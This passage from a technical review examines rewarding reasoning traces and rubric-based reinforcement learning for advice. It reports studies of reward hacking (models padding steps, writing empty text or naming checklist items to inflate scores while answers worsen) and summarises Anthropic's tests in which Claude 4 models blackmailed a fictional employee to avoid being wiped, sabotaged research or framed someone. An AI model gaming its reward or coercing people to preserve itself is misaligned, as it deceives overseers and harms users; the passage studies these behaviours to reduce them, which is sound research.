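| Xie and colleagues | 8B | 67.3% | 72.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 32B | 72.3% | 75.8% |

The percentages are averages over each study's own tests, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows. All six models improved, but they are small by current standards, and larger models may have less to gain.

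The balance between the rubric reward and the outcome reward also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) varied the weight of the rubric reward for models that answer questions about sound. Accuracy rose until the weight reached 0.5 and then fell, because the model increasingly learned to satisfy the rubric instead of answering correctly. Accuracy was still higher at every weight tested than with the outcome reward alone. Developers training models on advice can't find the best weight this way, because they have no measure of accuracy.

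Another reason to expect less from the same method on advice is that a right answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning when there are only two options. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested models on choosing the better of two responses and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed justification 26% of the time, and a small open model did so 44% of the time. Even if the daughter's question had an answer key, either "care home" or "no care home", criteria selected for their correlation with it would be much noisier than criteria selected on a competition problem.

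### When the scorer misreads the reasoning

The successful trials all linked the process reward to correct answers. Without that link, the result depends on how well the scorer distinguishes good reasoning from text that resembles it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a mathematical solution.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using only process scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute about 43% of the increase to stylistic shortcuts. The experiment shows that process scores can get close to the maximum even when a model solves very few of the problems. It doesn't show that training on these scores destroys an ability, because a model that small could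 hardly have solved many of the problems under any reward.

The policy exploited each reward model differently. One model estimates the chance of success at the end of the solution, and the policy learned to satisfy it with elaborate but flawed reasoning. The other identifies the first error and scores a solution by its worst step. The policy learned to write very little for this model, because text with no substance contains no errors. Both exploits have counterparts in advice. A trace can list a dozen considerations that serve no purpose, or it can make only statements nobody would dispute, such as that the decision is hard and the father's wishes matter.

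If the score is the average over the steps, padding may help. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out by how much. Take a solution of $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and add $m$ steps that only restate earlier ones and have an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$. The overall score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right)$$

Padding therefore raises the average score whenever the restatements score higher than the original steps. Adding five restatements that score 0.9 to five steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.75. In the care-home case, "He has fallen twice" is certainly correct, while "his wish to stay should outweigh the risk" is open to argument. A scorer that looks for correct steps will probably give the first a higher score, so repeating the facts would raise the average and taking a position would lower it.

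Shihab and colleagues tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions, changing the text but not the answer. For the most susceptible model, adding redundant steps raised the score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. For another, rearranging steps that didn't depend on each other lowered the correlation between its scores and correctness from an already low 0.38 to 0.23. Words such as "clearly" also distorted the scores.

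Some of these results depend on how the experimenter changes the text. Tiwari and colleagues found that adding or removing redundant wording changed the scores of two reward models by less than 0.1 in nearly every case. Extra words within a step seem to matter less than extra steps, since one of the two was the model that Shihab and colleagues found most vulnerable to padding. That model also kept giving high scores when Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with a different question, which is a worse fault in a model meant to check reasoning.

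Developers sometimes deliberately reward reasoning for looking like a series of steps. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a method for training models to support hospital decisions, includes an optional reward that counts markers such as numbered lists, bullet points and transition words in the reasoning. Three markers earn full credit, regardless of the reasoning's content.

Step scores can also reduce the accuracy of a model that reasons well without them. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had seven models solve mathematics problems one step at a time. At each step the model wrote five possible continuations, and a process reward model chose which to keep. The four standard mathematical models improved, in some cases by more than 70% relative to their original accuracy. The three reasoning models, which write long traces that include checks and reconsideration,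 did not improve, and accuracy fell by as much as 14%.

To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues looked for features inside the reward model that were consistently more active on reasoning models' traces. Of the 50 they found, 40 responded to formatting such as spacing and special characters. They conclude that the reward model judges these traces by their style. That goes a little far, because they had selected features that distinguish these traces from other text, and formatting is one of the main differences. A feature can also respond to spacing without much influencing the score. The loss of accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation, but it was measured on one reward model and involved no training. A reward model trained on long traces might do better.

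Advice is usually scored by general language models given a rubric, and these have different weaknesses from the mathematics scorers. A model that can recognise an argument may well be harder to fool with blank lines. But errors should be easier to identify in mathematics than in advice, because a step in algebra is either right or wrong, and the scorers still missed many wrong steps.

### What happened when Anthropic taught reasons

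The most encouraging result outside mathematics and medicine concerns how a model behaves when it faces a dilemma itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a problem in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes did seriously harmful things to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one test, a model working through a company's emails learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

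The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios testing each behavior. The average rate across the three was 22%. They then tried several sets of training examples. Nearly all the training was by imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce example responses and received no score for its own.

Researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant didn't misbehave. Training on these responses only reduced the rate of misbehavior to 15%.

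The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly within established rules and argue against unjust rules without breaking them. The model behaved acceptably in both sets, but the new responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the old ones ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new set cut the rate to about 3%. The difference remained when the researchers cut the datasets to the same size, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered the rate to about 1%.

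In the third dataset, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and the assistant answered thoughtfully and in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. This dataset had 3 million tokens and worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had 85 million. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, so the model hadn't merely learned to recognise the tests.

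To produce the advice, Claude drafted a response under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions made no clear difference.

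In one example from after the training, the model considers blackmailing Kyle, telling the management about the affair, raising concerns about the rushed timetable, complying, and trying to persuade someone. It rejects blackmail as a violation of privacy and a form of coercion, notes that the company's leaders have approved the decision, and complies. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often acknowledged in their reasoning that it was ethically doubtful, but put their assigned goal first.

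Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the action alone. The fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence for this, because the assistant avoided the misconduct in both sets of examples. But the extra instruction could have changed what the assistant did as well as what it said. In one published example, the assistant lists its ethical obligations, then plans to document the situation openly and raise its objections through proper channels. This differs from quietly doing the job, even if neither is misconduct. A cleaner comparison would keep the assistant's actions identical and change only the reasons.

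The rewriting result is even harder to interpret, because the rewritten advice was closer to the constitution in every respect. It may have recommended different things as well as giving better reasons. The first drafts presumably contained reasons too, and training on those hardly helped, so the presence of an explanation can't be what made the difference. The quality of the explanation could have mattered, or simply the values in it. Other experiments in the same work don't settle the question. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but the stories narrated the characters' reasons as well as their actions.

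Three features of the study limit what it shows about rewarding deliberation. First, the training was mostly imitation, which avoids the main danger of a reward, because a model copying good examples isn't being rewarded for text that a judge overrates. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same questions had similar effects, but they give no figures. Second, the "reasoning" was the explanation in the final response. All these datasets had the model's extended thinking switched off, so there was no separate reasoning trace to train. Third, the study measured the model's own conduct. Training on advice made Claude less likely to blackmail anyone, but nobody measured whether it gave better advice. A model could learn from these examples never to deceive or coerce and still tell the daughter to choose the care home too quickly.

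### Rewarding arguments about dilemmas

A direct test for advice would reward the reasoning trace on questions like the daughter's, then judge the recommendations by criteria not used in training. The closest studies each do only part of this. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, but it rewarded the decision and the reasoning together, so the effect of the reasoning reward can't be separated out. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) rewarded moral reasoning in a cooperation game, and a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on separate moral questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. But rewarding moral actions caused the same fall, and the accuracy of two smaller models did not drop.

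De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) came closest to answering this question in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue well about dilemmas also judges them better. Their 156 dilemmas came from four classic novels, and a logic program confirmed that each one allowed no compromise between two duties. The model they trained, a small Gemma model from Google, argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.

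The model wrote eight answers at a time, then compared every pair in both orders and judged which was better argued. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A length penalty discouraged it from winning by writing more. The researchers blocked the reward's direct effect on the trace, so the reward applied only to the visible answer.

The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when people had a strong preference. The judge was therefore reasonably accurate, so if better arguments lead to better judgments, training with this reward had a fair chance of showing it.

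The answers did become more decisive. After training, swapping the order of the options in ambiguous moral scenarios changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. On 1,391 posts from people asking for everyday advice, the share of evasive answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. People who want advice to reach a conclusion would consider this an improvement.

Training did not improve the model's conclusions. In the test on everyday advice, the researchers also gave the model each side's account of the same conflict to see whether it would agree with both. It did so in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. Such a model would tell the daughter she is right to move her father and the father he is right to stay. The model also accepted the user's framing of the problem more often after training. The rate rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and a larger judge model confirmed the increase.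 In the daughter's case, the model could accept that the care home is safer without asking what causes the falls. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a test of matching fables to their morals, which was the only test with right answers.

The policy learned to word its answers more like verdicts, which suggests that the reward favoured this style. "Must" and "should" became much more common, and of all the stylistic features the researchers tracked, these words had the strongest association with a high reward. "Because", "though" and "even if", which introduce reasons and concessions, became rarer.

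The experiment used one small model, and fables are very different from family decisions. It also rewarded arguments in the final response, so a reward on the trace might work differently. In one variation, the researchers let the reward act on the trace as well. The verdicts became as stable under reordering as in the main experiment, but the model was more sycophantic. Even then, the judge compared the visible arguments, not the quality of the trace.

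Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt had larger effects than the training. With these examples, reordering the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts, and the model sided with both parties in 26.8% of conflicts instead of 45.3%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of the advice posts, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut moral scenarios impossible to resolve, compared with 5 before.

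## Does a higher checklist score mean better advice?

A model can score higher on a checklist while giving worse advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

Both figures come from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that several physicians agreed on and that weren't used in training. One such criterion is whether the response states clearly that someone needs emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses on both sets of criteria, so a difference between judges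 can't explain why the scores moved apart. Its verdicts on the appropriateness criteria matched physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician's did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Appropriateness fell in all three training runs, and it fell even further in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5.

The researchers switched off the model's thinking mode, so there was no separate reasoning trace, and the judge scored the final response. The other rubric-training experiments in this section also scored final responses. Applying these results to rewards on reasoning traces is therefore an inference.

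### What the model learned to write

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The first is that a referral to emergency care shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help. The second is that the response should ask for the facts needed to tell whether the baby needs emergency care, or say what to do in each likely situation. In another case, the model didn't advise calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer.

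The fall in appropriateness doesn't prove that the model's recommendations changed, because the physicians' criteria penalise advice that is hard to find as well as advice that is wrong. On about 45% of these criteria, a more lenient judge passed the trained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it, compared with 27.5% before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the key decision was often still in the answer, buried under a lot of other material. A frightened parent may well miss it, which is a real failure, though a different one from telling the parent to stay at home.

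Appropriateness also fell early in training. When the researchers repeated the 300-step training and tested the model every 50 steps, its score had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test. A developer tracking only coverage would have missed this drop.

Judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. Each judge compared two anonymous answers to a question in both orders, and the researchers counted only the pairs where it chose the same answer both times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of these pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, in 93.6%. The preference therefore doesn't depend on the physicians' checklist, though its size differs a lot between the judges.

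### Why a weighted sum rewards the wrong things

The researchers could see the problem with the reward before training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, made one small edit to each, and scored them again on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer without changing its meaning.

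An answer could therefore score about six points higher after losing its main recommendation and gaining one medical term. In the care-home case, this would be like deleting the advice to have the father's capacity assessed and adding the words "a falls alarm".

The reason is in the formula. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model meets criterion $i$, then with positive weights its expected reward is

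$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion adds its own share to the total, regardless of the other criteria or how hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct decision about how urgently someone needs care with a reminder to drink fluids. If both have the same weight, they earn the same reward, although the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong and the reminder is easy to add. A policy can therefore make up for a missed decision with a few reminders, and the score includes no penalty for the extra reading.

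This argument is about which behaviour earns a higher reward, but training doesn't always produce that behaviour. The researchers therefore tested several other explanations.

Length was the obvious possible cause. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness hardly changed, at 27.1. Length could be part of the problem, though, because the shorter answers, at 6,800 characters, were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

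Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria and gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and appropriateness was 25.3. The care-home rubric had the same problem on a small scale, since trace B needed a weight above 7 on one criterion to overtake trace A. A penalty for drifting from the starting model restored most of the appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. Changing the evaluation judge left the ranking of the models nearly the same.

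The training data didn't cause the low appropriateness score of 26.0. The dataset comes with example responses, each the best of six by rubric score. A model trained only to imitate these reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model, and its coverage rose as well, though its accuracy on a test drawn from medical exams fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. The rubric score therefore helped to select good example answers, but made the model's answers much worse when it was used as a reward.

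### Making criteria count only together

The paper's remedy is to sort the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the response meets everything in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids the fault described by a negative one, and 0 otherwise. With groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

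The product is 1 if every $q_i$ in the group is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the group contributes either its whole weight or nothing.

For the daughter's question, the first group could contain the criteria that settle the decision, and the second could contain those about the people and options involved.

| Group | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers whether the father can decide; says which consideration prevails, and why; avoids advising action without consulting him | 9 | 0 | 9 |
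| Considers what the father wants; considers the strain on the daughter; compares an alternative | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total out of 16** | **16** | **7** | **9** |

Trace A had 13 points under the weighted sum. It now has 7, because it doesn't identify which consideration prevails and so loses all the points in the first group. Trace B keeps its 9 points and now ranks above Trace A. An empty trace, which used to get 3 points for avoiding the penalty, now gets none.

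The result depends on the grouping, though. If the father's wishes and the penalty swapped groups, Trace B would fail both groups and score 0, while A would still score 7. Someone has to choose the groups, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of mandatory criteria in *KWBench*.

Grouping also changes how much small improvements add to the expected reward. Suppose the model's responses consider the father's capacity 90% of the time, state which consideration prevails 10% of the time, and always avoid the penalty. Under the weighted sum, ten more percentage points on either of the first two criteria would add 0.019. Under grouping, if the criteria are independent, ten more points on capacity would add 0.006, while ten more points on stating which consideration prevails, the criterion the model usually fails, would add 0.051.

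In the full method, a language model sorts 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a *failure clause*. This clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the response earns nothing for that group, whatever else it contains. The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter model did with this reward and several others.

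| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion on focus and fit | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the criterion on focus and fit | 43.1 | 35.3 |

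The full method recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, so most of the gain came from how the criteria were combined. In tests before training, naming an item no longer raised the grouped reward, and the failure clauses changed the result of the needless test from a tiny gain to a loss of 5.8 points.

Strict all-or-nothing groups don't seem to be essential. Having a judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked just as well, as did giving partial credit for each group. In all of these versions, no single criterion earns points by itself. The overall score is convenient for developers because it requires no grouping.

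Even the full method left the model 17 points below where it started. Its answers still averaged 9,800 characters, because the score adds up points across groups. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 original criteria became four groups, with weights of 59 for urging immediate medical evaluation, 118 for explaining the possible causes, 36 for describing the likely tests and 20 for clear writing. A response that never urges immediate medical evaluation can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 0.75.

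Putting all the criteria into one group would close this gap. But with a single group, all eight sampled answers received the same reward on about two thirds of the questions, so the model learned nothing from those questions.

It is also debatable how much better the untrained model was. Its answers were short and cautious, and left out most of what the detailed criteria required. In blind comparisons with the model trained with the full method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33.1% of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80.2%.

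### Which kinds of task are vulnerable

The researchers ran the same experiment on science questions, general dialogue and writing. To compare these areas with medicine, they used the same four criteria in all four, such as whether the response addresses the main request first and whether it includes only helpful material. The weighted sum lowered the score on these criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing.

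Writing was the only area with no decline, and the blind judges almost never preferred the untrained model's writing. In dialogue, both judges also preferred the trained model, despite its lower score. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90.3%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently disagreed about whether the added completeness was worth the loss of focus.

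The edit tests explain part of this pattern. A response can meet many medical criteria by just mentioning an item, but a typical science criterion might require it to derive a threshold energy from a particular quantity. Naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of 300 science answers. Science answers still got longer, because relevant but unrequested material raised the reward in every area. The researchers don't know why this did no harm in the writing area.

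Everyday advice is probably more like medicine. The user needs a decision, and a model can name considerations far more easily than it can weigh them. Nearly two fifths of the philosophers' criteria in *MOREBENCH* are about identifying considerations. But nobody has run this experiment on family dilemmas, and the four areas also differ in their rubrics. The science rubrics have about 7.5 criteria per question and include negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32, all with positive weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

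### Judge errors and missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal a few months earlier but explained it differently. They distinguish two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important.

To measure the first problem, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two different judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one, agreed on 92.1%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

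$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_t} w_j u_j}{\sum_{j \in C_t} w_j}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the questions, that the judge credits at step $t$ and didn't credit at the previous check. The weight of criterion $j$ is $w_j$, and $u_j$ is 1 if all three panel members say the response fails it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge's only new credits go to a response to the daughter, for considering the father's wishes (weight 3), considering her own strain (2) and saying which consideration prevails (3). If the panel unanimously rejects only the last, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

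With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit the model was learning to earn came from the judge's errors. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under the weak judge, the rate rose about as much for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the smaller one, so training a more capable model didn't avoid the problem.

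These rates are probably too low, since one dissenting panel member is enough to clear a credit. The panel members are language models, so they could share some of the training judge's mistakes.

The three types of judge error described earlier each accounted for about a third of the 53,447 false credits, from 29.4% for matching only the topic to 36.0% for accepting part of a requirement. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The most frequent mistake was giving credit when only one of two required elements was present. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward weighing, because a criterion such as "says which consideration prevails, and why" has two elements, and the second shows the reasoning.

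A better judge reduced these errors but didn't solve the second problem. The panel compared the model's answers before and after medical training with the strong judge. Its three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised the answers' completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 on a seven-point scale, but lowered their factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, their conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and their overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

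Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics measure. Criteria that require a response to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. The philosophers who wrote the *MOREBENCH* criteria gave fewer than one in ten a negative weight, so their rubrics have a similar imbalance.

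A side experiment in the paper raises doubts about what such training teaches. When the researchers put the medical criteria into the untrained model's prompt, its answers earned 0.75 of the available reward from the panel. Without the criteria in the prompt, the model trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38. The untrained model could already write what the criteria required when given them. This fits Zhu and Lazar's finding that even small models can list the considerations in a moral case.

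Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the way the existing criteria are added up. The second paper's results support both explanations. Its extra criterion on focus and fit covers whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Adding this criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Combining it with the full method raised appropriateness to 43.1.

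That extra criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight and covered almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers left it out of their method. A developer without that concern should include one, since a checklist for advice needs some criterion that a response can't satisfy by listing more considerations. But even with both repairs, the model was still 11 points below the untrained one.

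### Making shortcuts harder to learn

A fixed rubric gives the model being trained the same target at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric at each training step. Every answer to a question was scored with the same reduced rubric so that the scores remained comparable. Without dropout, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical questions climbed to 72%, but a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

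Dropping about half the criteria made the decline smaller. Over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's average was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. Drop rates between 30% and 50% worked best. Dropping similarly worded criteria together also helped, because otherwise a near-copy of the missing criterion kept rewarding the same shortcut. A rival method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than no change, with 27.0% in medicine.

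Dropout mainly protected what the model had already gained, since the model's best scores during training were about the same with and without it. Dropout can't correct a rubric that prefers the wrong answer because, as Yang and colleagues show, randomly dropping criteria shrinks each one's expected contribution by the same factor. If half of the care-home criteria are dropped at each step, trace A earns 6.5 points on average and trace B earns 4.5, so the model still learns to write like A. The stronger judge also used the full checklist, so the experiment measured coverage more accurately but didn't measure appropriateness.

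In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known faults into a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the normal score whenever a response contained one irrelevant feature, such as a blessing, a particular word or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before any training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

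The model began to exploit some features after 68 steps and others only after 478. Exploitation began sooner for features that already tended to occur in good answers early in training. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took longest. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but it is worrying for rewarding deliberation. Phrases like "on the other hand" and "it depends on whether" probably occur more often in careful advice, so if a judge over-rewards them, a model is likely to start exploiting them early.

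### Does visible deliberation sway the judge?

A reward on the reasoning trace would normally use the same kinds of rubric and judge, so points from easy criteria could make up for a missing decision there too. The harm might be different. Much of the damage in the medical experiment came from answers so long that the user could miss the advice, and a long trace wouldn't cause that problem if the user never saw it. But hiding the trace also removes a reason to keep it short. In mathematics, where Tiwari and colleagues rewarded the reasoning steps, scores came close to the maximum while nearly all the answers were wrong.

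A judge that reads the trace may also rate the final recommendation more highly. The closest test is in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026). Judges decided whether an answer was correct, first seeing only the answer and then the answer with the reasoning that had produced it. One set of answers came from a small Qwen model, which had answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table gives the judges' error rates, converted from the published figures, which add up only if they are read as shares of all the answers.

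| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The judges saw the same answers with and without the reasoning. With the reasoning, the weakest of these judges accepted nearly every answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter and rejected many right answers along with the wrong ones. When a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

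Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as a remark about the Earth's orbit. This cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start of the text, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. So the judge was responding partly to how smoothly the text read, especially at the start. The judges had to give a verdict immediately and might do better if they could reason first. The questions also had right answers, which a judge could sometimes check from memory. A judge couldn't check advice on the daughter's question that way, so it would have to rely even more on how the deliberation reads.

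This experiment compares some reasoning with none, but doesn't vary the amount. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) did vary it, using people instead of judge models. Participants knew that the AI lacked one relevant piece of information. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Seeing some reasoning made them more trusting, but seeing more of it made no further difference.

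None of these studies gave a judge the same advice after both short and long deliberation, although the materials for such a test exist. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) constructs replies to dilemmas that give different reasons for the same recommendation, stated in a standard closing sentence. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) includes insertions that imitate reflection, such as a passage that leans towards the right answer but switches to the wrong one "after further reflection". A developer could put a brief argument, a long one and an imitation of reflection before the same closing sentence about a month's trial stay, and ask the judge to rate only the recommendation. Any difference between the ratings would come from the text before the recommendation.

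## How can a reward for reasoning leave the recommendation unchanged?

Suppose the rubric lists the right considerations, the judge makes no mistakes, and training produces more thorough traces. The model may still make the same recommendation as before, because a score on the trace affects the recommendation only indirectly.

### What the update does to the recommendation

The simplest case is a reward that depends only on the reasoning trace. The argument below comes from the standard formula for reinforcement training, not from an experiment.

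Given a prompt $p$, the policy draws a trace $c$ and then an answer $a$, which here is the recommendation:

$$\pi_\theta(c,a\mid p)=\pi_\theta(c\mid p)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)$$

The first factor is the trace step and the second is the answer step. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If $R(c)$ is the trace's score, training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average score fastest. This direction, the gradient, has one term for each step:

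$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)\big]$$

The answer step's term is zero. To see this, hold the trace fixed and average over the answers that could follow it:

$$R(c)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)=R(c)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)=R(c)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

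The score for the reasoning is the same whichever answer follows, so it factors out of the sum over answers. The probabilities of the answers add up to 1 for any $\theta$, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) proves more generally that a reward that comes before an action contributes nothing, on average, to the training of that action.

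For example, suppose a trace scores 0.9, and the model then recommends the care home 80% of the time and carers at home 20% of the time. A single parameter, the log-odds, controls the balance between them. Each time the model samples the care home, the update pushes this parameter 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 towards the care home. Each time it samples carers, the update pushes it 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 the other way. The model samples the care home four times as often, so the pushes cancel on average.

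In a single update, a high-scoring trace makes the recommendation that came with it more likely, because every token in the sample usually gets the same advantage. Over many samples, these effects cancel. Comparing scores within a group doesn't change this, because the advantages still depend only on the traces.

The cancellation holds only on average, so a finite training run can still change the recommendation. For the answer step, a score on the trace works like a random reward because it carries no information about which recommendation is better. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with purely random rewards. Four of eight runs that started from a version with 13.5% accuracy ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the same stage of the model's development, the average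 change ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 26.8. The random rewards applied to whole outputs, so improvements in the written working may explain some of the gains.

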